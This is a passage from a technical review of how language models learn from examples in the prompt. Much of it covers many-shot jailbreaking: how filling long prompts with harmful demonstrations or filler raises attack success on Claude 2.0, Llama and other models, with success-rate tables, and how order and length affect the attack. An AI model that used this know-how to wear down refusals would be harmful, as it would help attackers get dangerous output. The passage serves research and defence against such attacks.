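Removing the five heads left about three fifths of the gap, and copying by other heads in the late layers can't account for most of that remainder. Across the real datasets, removing every attention head after layer 16 shrank the average gap by about 40%, hardly more than removing the five did. Other heads do seem to copy on the toy task, where removing 15, 35 or 75 high-scoring heads improved performance further.

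When GPT-J stops after layer 16, correct labels already give an advantage of 16.3 points, or 58% of the final gap, so something in the first 16 layers must depend on the labels. Copying could start in those layers, or permuted demonstrations could produce a weaker or different representation of the task. Todd and colleagues' function vectors make the second explanation plausible, since they work when inserted about a third of the way through the layers. Halawi and colleagues did not test for this.

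Ablation may also misestimate the size of the effect. Halawi and colleagues note that setting a head's output to zero can put the model into a state that never occurred in training, which can itself reduce accuracy. They suggest using the head's average output instead. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones. When Liu zeroed the heads in Pythia-1B that contributed most directly to the wrong answer, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on prompts with balanced labels fell.

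Liu had more success replacing the outputs of four heads with those they produce on a matching prompt with correct labels, which recovered 87.6% of the lost probability. This shows that a few heads can transmit enough information to restore the right answer, but not that they caused the wrong one. The replacement outputs came from a prompt with correct demonstrations, so they may simply have added support for "dog". Only one of the four was among the heads Liu had identified as contributing directly to the wrong answer, so the two experiments test different sets of heads.

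The remaining gap shows that copying by a few late heads doesn't explain all the effects of false labels, but it doesn't refute copying.

### The cost of removing the heads

Ye and colleagues argue that permanently switching off false induction heads to stop a model from copying mistakes could damage useful abilities. They describe a permuted-label task as two steps, in which the model first classifies the input and then applies a rule that turns each label into another. The off-by-one sums in their study have the same structure, with "add one" as the second step. A head that fetches the second step helps whenever the user wants the unusual rule.

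Their evidence comes from the six function-induction heads in Gemma-2 9B. Replacing these heads' outputs also reduced accuracy on a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, on multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters, and on addition in base 8. The base-8 result is the least worrying because the model was already poor at this task, making the right adjustment in only 14–16% of the sums whose answers differ from ordinary addition. Halawi and colleagues removed five heads in a different model, GPT-J, and nobody has shown that those heads support a cipher, so the objection is an inference from similar behaviour.

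Other work makes the objection more credible. In the pattern task from *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, removing three or more induction heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ability to recognise the matching inputs by about three quarters. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, when the prompt held no usable information about the correct label, suppressing induction heads instead raised accuracy towards the level the model reached without demonstrations. Induction heads can therefore help or harm performance, depending on whether the prompt is a reliable guide to the correct answer.

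When Halawi and colleagues removed five attention heads, accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. This doesn't settle whether the model needs those heads to learn labels from the prompt, because the 14 datasets were mostly ordinary tasks with familiar labels, on which a model can partly rely on prior knowledge. A fairer test would remove the same heads and measure accuracy with invented labels, which the model can learn only from the prompt.

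### Retrieval, recognition or both

The evidence for retrieval is strongest where prior knowledge can't supply the answer. The private messages and the "foo" and "bar" labels show that models learn mappings from the prompt, though they could do this through a kind of learning other than retrieval. False induction heads are better evidence because they look up and return false labels, which contributes to the model's mistakes.

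Task recognition better explains the small losses that Min and colleagues measured, and the improved accuracy on the duplicate-question task when all the labels were wrong. It also explains how a model can answer "dog" when that label is missing from the prompt.

Neither process alone can explain the partial flips. The model text-davinci-002 mostly but not completely followed swapped labels, and instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning new labels but less likely to reverse familiar ones. Results from GPT-J's layers suggest that the ordinary answer forms first and the labels in the prompt then shift the model away from it. The results in GPT-NeoX were weak, so this order may not be universal.

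Bayes' rule in log-odds also adds prior knowledge to evidence from the prompt, so the behavioural results don't show that the second process is retrieval. To distinguish retrieval from Bayesian updating, experiments need to use prompts long enough for the ceiling on an average to show, and measure the whole curve, not only its endpoint.

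## Many-shot jailbreaking and the toy model of its power law

Many-shot jailbreaking uses prompts long enough to show how a model's behaviour changes as the number of demonstrations grows from one to hundreds. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack grows stronger with the number of demonstrations, following a power law. They also derived a power law from a simplified model of attention. This derivation gives an exponent of exactly 1, so measurements can contradict it.

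### How often the attack succeeded

Anil and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used three sets of questions. The first contained requests for help with malicious acts. The second contained yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third contained 568 harmless questions, and they counted the attack as successful if the model insulted the user.

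They put the malicious requests to Claude 2.0 and used a classifier to separate refusals from harmful answers. On 2,000 responses that people had labelled by hand, the classifier was right 98% of the time. The shares of harmful answers were:

| Demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0% | 0% |
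| 16 | 5.86% | 1.95% | 0.39% | 0% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 33.20% | 31.25% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 64.45% | 39.84% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 67.58% | 57.42% | 39.06% |

All these rates are multiples of 1/256, so each presumably comes from 256 responses and has a standard error of up to about three percentage points. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau, although the rate for discrimination barely rose between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

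Claude 2.0 needed far fewer demonstrations to start insulting users, doing so more than half the time after about eight. Insults reuse the same few words, which a model can copy from the demonstrations, whereas a useful answer to a malicious request requires content from the model's weights. The difference is therefore consistent with many-shot jailbreaking working partly through copying. But Claude's safety training may also have covered insults less thoroughly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

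Some members of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. HarmBench's creators had tried other attacks on this model, and the best of them succeeded on 2%.

### The fitted curve

Because harmful answers were rare with short prompts, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful responses. Its average over many requests followed the power law C·n⁻ᵅ + K, which Arora and colleagues later adopted.

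With enough demonstrations, the curves for all five models became straight lines on logarithmic axes. In Claude 2.0, the exponent α was similar for all four categories of malicious request.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws when they tested Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0 on six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

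A shared power-law shape is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because averaging over questions can create a power law by itself. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes this point about repeated attempts at a problem, where the average failure rate can follow a power law even though no single problem's failure rate does. For repeated jailbreak attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the exponent changes as attempts accumulate.

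The same can happen with demonstrations. Suppose the loss on each question falls exponentially, as e^(−λn), but the rate λ differs between questions. If λ follows a gamma distribution with shape α and rate b, the average loss is exactly

(1 + n/b)⁻ᵅ

When n is much larger than b, this is a power law with exponent α. In this example, α describes how the questions differ from each other, and we can't infer anything from it about how attention works.

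### Formatting and model size

Anil and colleagues changed the speaker labels in the demonstrations. In the insults test, the changes shifted the intercept of the power law but barely affected its slope. The new labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used the standard ones.

The model's internal vectors suggest why the slope stayed the same. When Anil and colleagues replaced the speaker labels with unrelated words, the vectors at those words came to resemble those at the normal labels within the first few exchanges. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which initially led the model to confuse the two speakers. The model apparently learned which label marked which speaker, after which the unusual labels would make little difference.

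Model size did affect the slope. Anil and colleagues fitted separate power laws to models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, and the larger models needed fewer demonstrations and had larger exponents.

However, an appendix to their paper complicates this finding. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every model size accurately fitted the results on two ordinary datasets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Only the floor, K, depended on model size.

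A lower floor makes a curve look steeper on logarithmic axes. With C = 4, α = ½ and K = 0, going from 4 to 64 demonstrations cuts the loss to a quarter, from 2 to 0.5 nats. With K = 1 and the same exponent, it only halves the loss, from 3 to 1.5 nats. Some of the apparent effect of size on the slope could therefore be an effect on the floor. This can't explain every case, though, because the shared-exponent formula failed on the psychopathy questions.

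### A toy model of averaging

The toy model has three stages. Early layers gather the information about each demonstration at its last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all these last tokens and averages the information they hold. The remaining layers combine this average with the new question to produce an answer, and no other information about the demonstrations reaches them.

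Anil and colleagues describe this as a simplification of the findings on function vectors. It suggests how demonstrations can lead a model to write something that none of them contains. The head only has to pass on a signal to comply, and later layers can supply the content from the model's weights.

Let vᵢ be the vector the head would output if it attended only to demonstration i. With n demonstrations, its output is

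hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

The derivation treats the demonstrations as independent random draws. Their vectors vary around a mean v̄, with a covariance matrix S that describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Averaging n of them leaves the mean unchanged and divides the covariance by n. The central limit theorem adds that the scaled deviation

wₙ = √n(hₙ − v̄)

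is approximately normally distributed for large n, with mean zero and covariance S.

Now let f(x + h) be the probability of a harmful answer when the question contributes x and the head contributes h. Since hₙ = v̄ + wₙ/√n, a second-order Taylor expansion around x + v̄ gives

f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v̄) + (1/√n)∇f·wₙ + (1/2n)wₙᵀHwₙ

Here ∇f is the gradient of f and H is its matrix of second derivatives, both taken at x + v̄. The middle term is zero on average because wₙ has mean zero. The average of wₙᵀHwₙ is tr(HS), the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix HS. Therefore

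E[f(x + hₙ)] ≈ f(x + v̄) + tr(HS)/(2n)

As n grows, the success rate approaches the limit f(x + v̄), and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Anil and colleagues' formula omits the factor of ½, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose f(h) = 0.9 − 0.2(h − 1)² and each demonstration contributes either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the mean and variance are both 1. A single demonstration then always gives a success rate of 0.7. The second derivative of f is −0.4, so the corrected formula gives 0.9 − 0.2/n, which is 0.7 for one demonstration. Without the ½, it would give 0.5. The omission changes the size of the gap but not the exponent.

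The same exponent applies to negative log-likelihood. Close to a nonzero limiting probability p∞,

−log p ≈ −log p∞ + (p∞ − p)/p∞

so the loss also approaches its floor as 1/n. In terms of the fitted law, α is 1 and K is −log p∞.

This derivation oddly implies that more demonstrations don't strengthen the average signal and only make it less noisy, because the expected value of hₙ is v̄ even when n is 1. For the success rate on deception to rise from 0.39% to 72.66%, almost every demonstration would have to produce a failure on its own, while their average produced a success.

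As more demonstrations reduce the noise, the success rate rises towards its limit only if tr(HS) is negative, which roughly means that f curves downwards around the average signal. If f curves upwards there, as the lower part of an S-shaped curve does, more demonstrations make a harmful answer less likely.

### Dilution of the start token

Anil and colleagues give a second route to 1/n that avoids these problems. A prompt usually begins with a special start token, and softmax attention always gives that token some weight. If its score is lower than each demonstration's by δ, its weight relative to a demonstration's is a = e^(−δ). The head's average output is then

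(n/(n + a))v̄ + (a/(n + a))v_start

where v_start is the vector the head would output if it attended only to the start token. The start token's share is a/(n + a), which is close to a/n when n is much larger than a. The average output therefore moves towards v̄ as demonstrations accumulate. The first-order term in the Taylor expansion no longer cancels, and it produces a gap proportional to 1/n.

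If the start token's score is instead 3 *higher* than each demonstration's, a is about 20. The start token then gets 95% of the weight with one demonstration, 56% with 16, 24% with 64 and 9% with 205. An attack that works this way would start weak and strengthen gradually, as the measured attack did.

This route is also closer to retrieval by averaging. The head outputs a weighted average over the demonstrations and one fixed entry, and the demonstrations together outweigh that entry when there are enough of them.

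### Is the exponent really 1?

The exponent does not depend on model size in either route. A larger model may have different vectors, a different f or a different a, but these affect only C and K. The toy model therefore implies that neither formatting nor model size should change the exponent, which is correct for formatting but wrong for size.

Dilution is a possible defence. On logarithmic axes, the start token's share falls with a local slope of n/(n + a). With a = 20, the slope is 0.44 at 16 demonstrations and 0.76 at 64. A larger model with a smaller a would have a steeper slope over the same range, even though both slopes eventually approach 1. But every curve would keep steepening as demonstrations were added, whereas Anil and colleagues reported straight lines.

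Their table of success rates allows a more direct check. If the success rate is p∞ − c/n, the rates at 64 and 128 demonstrations determine both constants, because p∞ = 2p₁₂₈ − p₆₄. The formula then predicts the rate at 205:

| Category | Predicted from 64 and 128 | Measured at 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 57% | 73% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 43% | 57% |
| Violence and hate | 35% | 39% |
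| Discrimination | 76% | 68% |

The combined standard error of each comparison is about five points, so the misses for deception and illegal goods are probably real. For deception, the formula's limit is 66%, and the measured rate had already exceeded it.

The 1/n approximation is for large n, and 64 demonstrations may be too few for it to hold. In that case, it would fail to describe much of the range in which Anil and colleagues measured the attack. It fits the data even less well at the low end. A gap proportional to 1/n closes by three quarters between one demonstration and four, but the measured success rates hardly changed. Bigelow and colleagues instead predict an S-shaped curve from a Bayesian model.

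Few researchers have published exponents to compare with 1. Anil and colleagues show their curves without stating the exponents or giving error bars. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 demonstrations and reported slopes. In the insults test, the slope for the original model was −0.013. Whichever base of logarithm they used, doubling the number of demonstrations lowered the negative log-likelihood per token by at most about 3%, whereas a 1/n curve with no floor would halve it.

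The attack was effective despite the small slope. One of the language models judging the responses rated 98% of them appropriate with no demonstrations, 58% with four and 4% with 48. Demonstrations may strongly affect the few tokens that decide whether a reply is insulting, while the rest depend mostly on the question. An average over all tokens would then have a high floor.

Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines without a floor, which complicates the comparison. For example, the curve 0.5 + 2/n has an exponent of 1, but it falls by only 15% between 16 and 64 demonstrations because the floor of 0.5 makes up most of its value. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) also fits straight lines without a floor. In one of its experiments, error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled, an exponent of about 0.09. Such shallow slopes are evidence against a plain 1/n law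 but don't rule out a 1/n approach to a high floor.

Arora and colleagues raised a different objection, based on the shape of the curve. In their comparison, laws that level off at both ends fitted language models better than the power law, which levels off only as n becomes large. They concluded that the toy model "must not capture the real mechanism". One of the better-fitting laws was a bounded power law that Anil and colleagues had also proposed:

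C(1 + n/n_c)⁻ᵅ + K

This objection holds against the simplified 1/n formula but not against the full dilution model. The start token's share, a/(n + a), equals 1/(1 + n/a), which levels off when n is small. If the loss changes in proportion to this share, it follows a bounded power law with n_c = a and α = 1. A fair test of dilution would fix α at 1 and check whether the fit to the whole curve becomes much worse.

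### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, the head attends equally to every demonstration, however similar it is to the new request. The model therefore omits weighting by similarity, which distinguishes retrieval from a general task signal.

Adding similarity would not necessarily change the curve. If the head gave demonstration i a weight wᵢ, the noise in its output would depend on Σwᵢ² instead of 1/n. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the sum is 0.51, so three demonstrations would reduce the noise about as much as two equally weighted ones. If the demonstrations come at random from the same source, Σwᵢ² still shrinks in proportion to 1/n once there are enough of them. A model that retrieves by similarity and one that does not could therefore have the same exponent and differ only in C, so even a perfect fit to 1/n would not show which was right.

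Anil and colleagues point out that continuing a sequence of one repeated token is a special case of their toy model. In this case, the previous-token head summarises and the induction head averages. The induction head attends equally to all earlier tokens because they all match, so the equal attention results from a lookup. The demonstrations in a jailbreak prompt differ, and a head that attended to similar requests would not weight them equally.

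To learn what happens in a real model, researchers would have to locate the head, check whether it attends equally, and test whether ablating it flattens the curve. Anil and colleagues left testing their proposed mechanisms to future work.

The derivation also assumes that each demonstration's vector is independent of the others. In a transformer, later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones, so their vectors may change as the prompt grows, as the vectors at the speaker labels do. Such changes could alter the curve even if the final head averages in the same way.

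### More demonstrations or just a longer prompt?

Adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, and length may weaken refusals by itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two effects in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, using 50 harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared sets in which 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples filled the longest prompt. The attacks' success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens.

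In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text worked about as well. In many tests, the success rate peaked early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. For large n, the toy model allows only a steady approach to a limit, so it doesn't predict this pattern.

These results are also difficult for retrieval to explain. Meaningless text doesn't show an assistant answering every question, so a defender can't argue that the model copies this willingness from it, as they could for harmless examples.

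However, Kim and colleagues' main comparisons included an instruction designed to weaken refusals. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have made the models more vulnerable to the refusal-weakening instruction rather than being an attack on its own.

They also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning. Harmful examples increased its success rate more than harmless ones did, as in-context learning would predict. Harmful examples were less effective in the tuned version than in the base model, while harmless ones were more effective. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. One explanation is that this training reduced the effect of harmful demonstrations but didn't prevent long prompts from weakening refusals.

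*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that length matters. Adding long, harmless text to harmful requests significantly raised success rates on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models. But length alone can't explain why many-shot jailbreaking worked on Claude 2.0, because it failed on requests about deception when every demonstration was about discrimination.

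If both effects contribute to a success rate, their sum may not follow a power law with a single exponent. Researchers could isolate the demonstrations' contribution by replacing harmful examples with harmless ones of the same length and fitting a curve to the difference in success rate.

### Newer models

Little has been published on how models released in 2026 respond to many-shot jailbreaking. There are more detailed results for o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason before answering. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack succeeded on less than 5% of a standard set of harmful requests. On a reworded set, the rate reached 25%, but in many of those cases it was unclear whether answering broke the rules.

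Zaremba and colleagues also used arithmetic, where success is unambiguous. The models had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage, which contained demonstrations in which the answer was always 42, or one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. Longer passages made the attack more successful. At any given length, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning.

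The "seven times" attack also failed when the models did very little reasoning. It succeeded more often as reasoning increased, then less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think that the models with very little reasoning lacked the computation to follow the pattern. Copying an earlier answer would not have worked, because the model had to solve the new problem and multiply the result by seven. The demonstrations conveyed a rule instead of an answer, as with the off-by-one sums that Ye and colleagues studied.

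The toy model describes a single pass through the network, so it does not cover the later decline. Its formula for hₙ has no term for how a model that reasons can write intermediate steps and use them to check the instruction to ignore the passage.

Recent tests of leading models have focused on attacks other than many-shot jailbreaking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, while the others use techniques such as role-play and prompt injection. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These rates can't be used to estimate many-shot results, because the most effective attack in that study varied by model. Claude 2.0's rate of 72.66% is also a poor guide to how often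 many-shot jailbreaking would succeed today.

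## Forecasting the jailbreak curve with Bayesian models

According to the latent-task account, many-shot jailbreaking works because each demonstration is evidence that the assistant in this conversation complies with harmful requests. Bayes' rule determines how quickly this evidence should change the model's behaviour, so the account can predict the shape of the jailbreak curve.

### Two tasks and a prior

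Suppose a model considers only two patterns. In pattern H the assistant answers harmful requests, and in pattern R it refuses them. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, Bayes' rule gives the odds of H after n of them:

P(H | examples) / P(R | examples) = P(H)/P(R) × Lⁿ

L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable each example is under H than under R. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

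log odds = log prior odds + n log L

Each example adds the same amount to the log odds. Converting log odds back into a probability produces an S-shaped curve.

With a prior probability of 0.001 and a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds start at 1 to 999 and double with every example. They are even after about 10 examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prior ten times lower delays this only to about 13:

| Examples | Probability of H, prior 0.001 | Probability of H, prior 0.0001 |
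|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 51% | 9% |
| 13 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% |

A developer who makes the harmful pattern ten times less likely in advance therefore costs the attacker three more examples.

While H is unlikely, each example doubles its probability, so the negative log-likelihood falls by 0.69 nats per example. Once H is likely, each example halves the probability that H is false. This curve is therefore not a power law at either end. In the toy model of attention, by contrast, the gap to the limit halves only when the number of demonstrations doubles.

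### When evidence accumulates slowly

Real attacks on Claude 2.0 needed dozens of demonstrations, and later ones probably told the model less than early ones. A simple way to allow for this is to let the evidence grow as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, is the discount. With α = 0 and γ = ln 2, this is the example above. Larger discounts make the same change in the prior matter far more:

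| Discount α | Even odds, prior 0.001 | Even odds, prior 0.0001 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 examples | 13 | 3 |
| ¼ | 21 | 31 | 10 |
| ½ | 99 | 177 | 77 |
| ¾ | about 9,900 | about 31,000 | about 21,000 |

So whether lowering the prior is a useful defence depends on a number that Bayes' rule doesn't supply.

Jailbreak success rates on Claude 2.0 rose slowly at first, as an S-shaped curve predicts, but the later rates are harder to match. With α set to ½ and the other two constants taken from the rates at 64 and 128 demonstrations, the formula misses the rates at 205 by an average of 11 percentage points across the four categories. The 1/n formula misses by the same amount.

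### A law with interpretable constants

Arora and colleagues derived a more detailed law for the probability of the demonstrated kind of response after n demonstrations:

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

P₊ is the probability of such a response under the demonstrated task, and P₋ is its probability under the alternative. The two values of ρ are the prior probabilities of the tasks. K, the efficiency, is the number of Bayesian updates that one demonstration is equivalent to. The expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable each task is after the demonstrations, so it rises towards P₊ with more demonstrations.

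K is necessary because the law would otherwise predict that the model learns too fast. If P₊ is 0.8 and P₋ is 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 80, and two demonstrations are enough to overcome a prior of 0.001. With K = 0.16, the effective ratio is 80^0.16, or about 2, and the model needs about ten demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on text from five hidden Markov models. Because they had generated the data, they could check the fitted constants as well as the curve, which is a stronger test than a good fit alone. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they were in the training data, and K was generally higher when each demonstration was longer and so more informative.

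The Bayesian law forecast better than the power law from the first 5% of each curve, with an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621. This advantage disappeared in forecasts from the first 10%, where the error averaged over the five model sizes was 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law.

The early success depended at least as much on a simplification as on Bayes' rule. The best-performing version sets several of the unobserved probabilities equal, which leaves fewer constants to fit. A version that let all of them vary had an error of 0.182, the worst of any law in the comparison.

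For language models trained on ordinary text, Arora and colleagues fitted whole curves and did not test forecasts. They used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six sets of questions covering reasoning, undesirable personality traits and harmful requests. The average errors were nearly equal:

| Law | Average error on seven models |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1599 |
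| Bayesian | 0.1628 |
| Bounded power law | 0.1637 |
| Power law | 0.1675 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. All the laws did much worse on harmful requests than on personality questions. For the Bayesian law, the error on harmful requests ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability being predicted.

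The jailbreak data also can't distinguish Bayesian updating from copying. Every demonstrated answer began with "Here is how", and Arora and colleagues measured the probability of that opening. An induction head could raise that probability by copying the phrase, without any inference about what kind of assistant was speaking.

### What instruction tuning changed

Arora and colleagues used fitted constants to investigate what safety training does to a model, comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model had lower priors on harmful answers and undesirable traits, but with enough demonstrations the fitted probability of the unwanted task still approached its maximum. They concluded that tuning had changed only the prior and left the model's knowledge of the behaviour intact.

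Experiments on the synthetic models partly support this. Fine-tuning on one of the five tasks shifted the prior towards that task, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. But with enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other four tasks.

In Llama, too, tuning changed more than the prior. On harmful requests, the fitted P₊ was 0.85 in the base model and 0.39 in the tuned one, so the tuned model's curve had a much lower ceiling. K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 on harmful requests but fell from 0.109 to 0.026 on narcissism. Each demonstration contributes K ln(P₊/P₋) of evidence, so changes in P₊ and P₋ can partly offset a change in K, which doesn't by itself show that the model learned faster or more slowly. The comparison supports the claim that the behaviour remained learnable in context, but the claim that tuning changed *only*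 the prior is too strong.

Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian reading of in-context learning, but they don't claim to have proved it, since laws with no Bayesian basis fitted equally well. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical critique, similarly points out that the original proof behind this reading concerns an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, and doesn't establish that a language model given an arbitrary prompt behaves the same way.

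### Adding a steering vector

Bigelow and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by changing the prior directly. They used activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. To build the vector, they took the average activations for answers that matched a persona and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added m times this vector at one layer. Their formula for the log odds of a matching answer is

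log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where a converts the strength of steering into log odds. Steering acts like a change in the prior, because adding am to the log odds multiplies the prior odds by e^(am). Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona takes over:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the earlier example with α = ½ and a prior of 0.0001, the odds became even after 177 demonstrations. Steering with am = 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed to 99.

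The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each one, the models saw up to 128 demonstrations and then answered yes or no to whether they would make a given statement. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. This gave 725 values per persona, to which they fitted four constants. They repeatedly left out up to three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the missing values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points, N*.

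The formula also worked on the financial-news task with permuted sentiment labels, where the correlation on held-out steering strengths was 0.96. The model needed many more demonstrations for this task than it did to adopt a persona. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was 0.91. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was again 0.98, and the larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for harmless traits that the model already tended to express.

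These predictions of an intervention's effects are good, but they don't forecast behaviour on long prompts from short ones. Whenever Bigelow and colleagues held out a steering strength, they still fitted the model to every prompt length at neighbouring strengths. Correlation can also miss systematic errors, since predictions that are all 10 points too high can still correlate perfectly with the results.

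The exponent 1−α in the formula does not come from Bayes' rule either, which implies that evidence from independent examples grows in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues replaced N with N^(1−α) because earlier experiments had found power laws. Their model assumes, but does not explain, that the loss on the nth example, above its floor, is An^(−α). Adding up these losses over N examples gives roughly AN^(1−α)/(1−α).

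The more distinctive prediction is that the effects of steering and demonstrations add in log odds, so steering moves the curve left or right without changing its shape. The data supported this within a limited range. But a model's final scores are sums of contributions from its components, and a steering vector that adds a constant to the score would produce the same shift whether the demonstrations worked through inference or lookup.

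The formula has other limits. It covers only a choice between two concepts, and it describes averages over many prompts, so it may be wrong about any particular prompt. Strong steering made the models' answers approach 50% even after many demonstrations, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that these experiments applied the vector the whole time the model was reading the examples, and that the formula doesn't cover a one-time change to the activations.

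### Do order effects refute the Bayesian account?

Bayesian updating on independent examples ignores their order, as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves. Shuffling the examples changes language models' answers, so the models can't be exact Bayesian predictors of this kind.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a stricter test. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then generates 20 more flips itself and predicts again. Averaged over many continuations, the prediction should still be 60%, because the model's own guesses contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings. Their predictions usually passed the test over short continuations but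 drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that result but argue that it sets the wrong standard. They measured how much worse a model's predictions were than an exact Bayesian's. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction on simulated coin flips and 0.039 bits on a task with four symbols, after they mixed in a 1% floor to avoid near-zero probabilities. These losses are small, since a fair coin flip carries one bit.

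They traced much of the order effect to the way transformers encode position. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration, predictions on a simple Bayesian task varied about 21 times less between orders. The same change badly damaged performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. A model that has to handle both tasks needs position information for the second, so it will probably show some order effects where order shouldn't matter.

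The violations also have sources other than position, at least in other kinds of transformer. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examined networks trained to choose between uncertain rewards. They failed every martingale test, even after a change to the architecture made them ignore order.

Language models can also learn to depend less on order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral filler. Without written-out reasoning, Qwen3 gave it more weight when it came first, and training reduced this bias by about three quarters. Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads in Qwen3-4B that counteract the opposite bias by suppressing whichever label appeared last. Disabling them nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct label, but left it biased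 towards the most recent one.

A small average loss is not very reassuring when an attacker can choose the order of the demonstrations. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that, in prompts with both harmful and harmless demonstrations, the harmful ones encouraged compliance most when they came immediately before the query. This held for every susceptible model. The formulas above can't predict this effect because they count demonstrations but ignore their order.

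A more flexible Bayesian model could allow for the task changing partway through a prompt. Recent examples would then be better evidence about the current task and should count for more. But the model would need an extra constant for how quickly old evidence loses its value. Like the positional bonus in the averaging account, that constant would need testing on new orderings of the examples.

### Could a lookup do the updating?

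Bayes' rule specifies what a learner should conclude from its evidence, but not how it gets there. Bigelow and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses and the physical mechanism that carries it out. If retrieval is the procedure and Bayesian updating describes the result, the two accounts are compatible.

In at least one case they coincide exactly. Suppose a coin has landed heads k times in n flips, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is

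(k + 1)/(n + 2)

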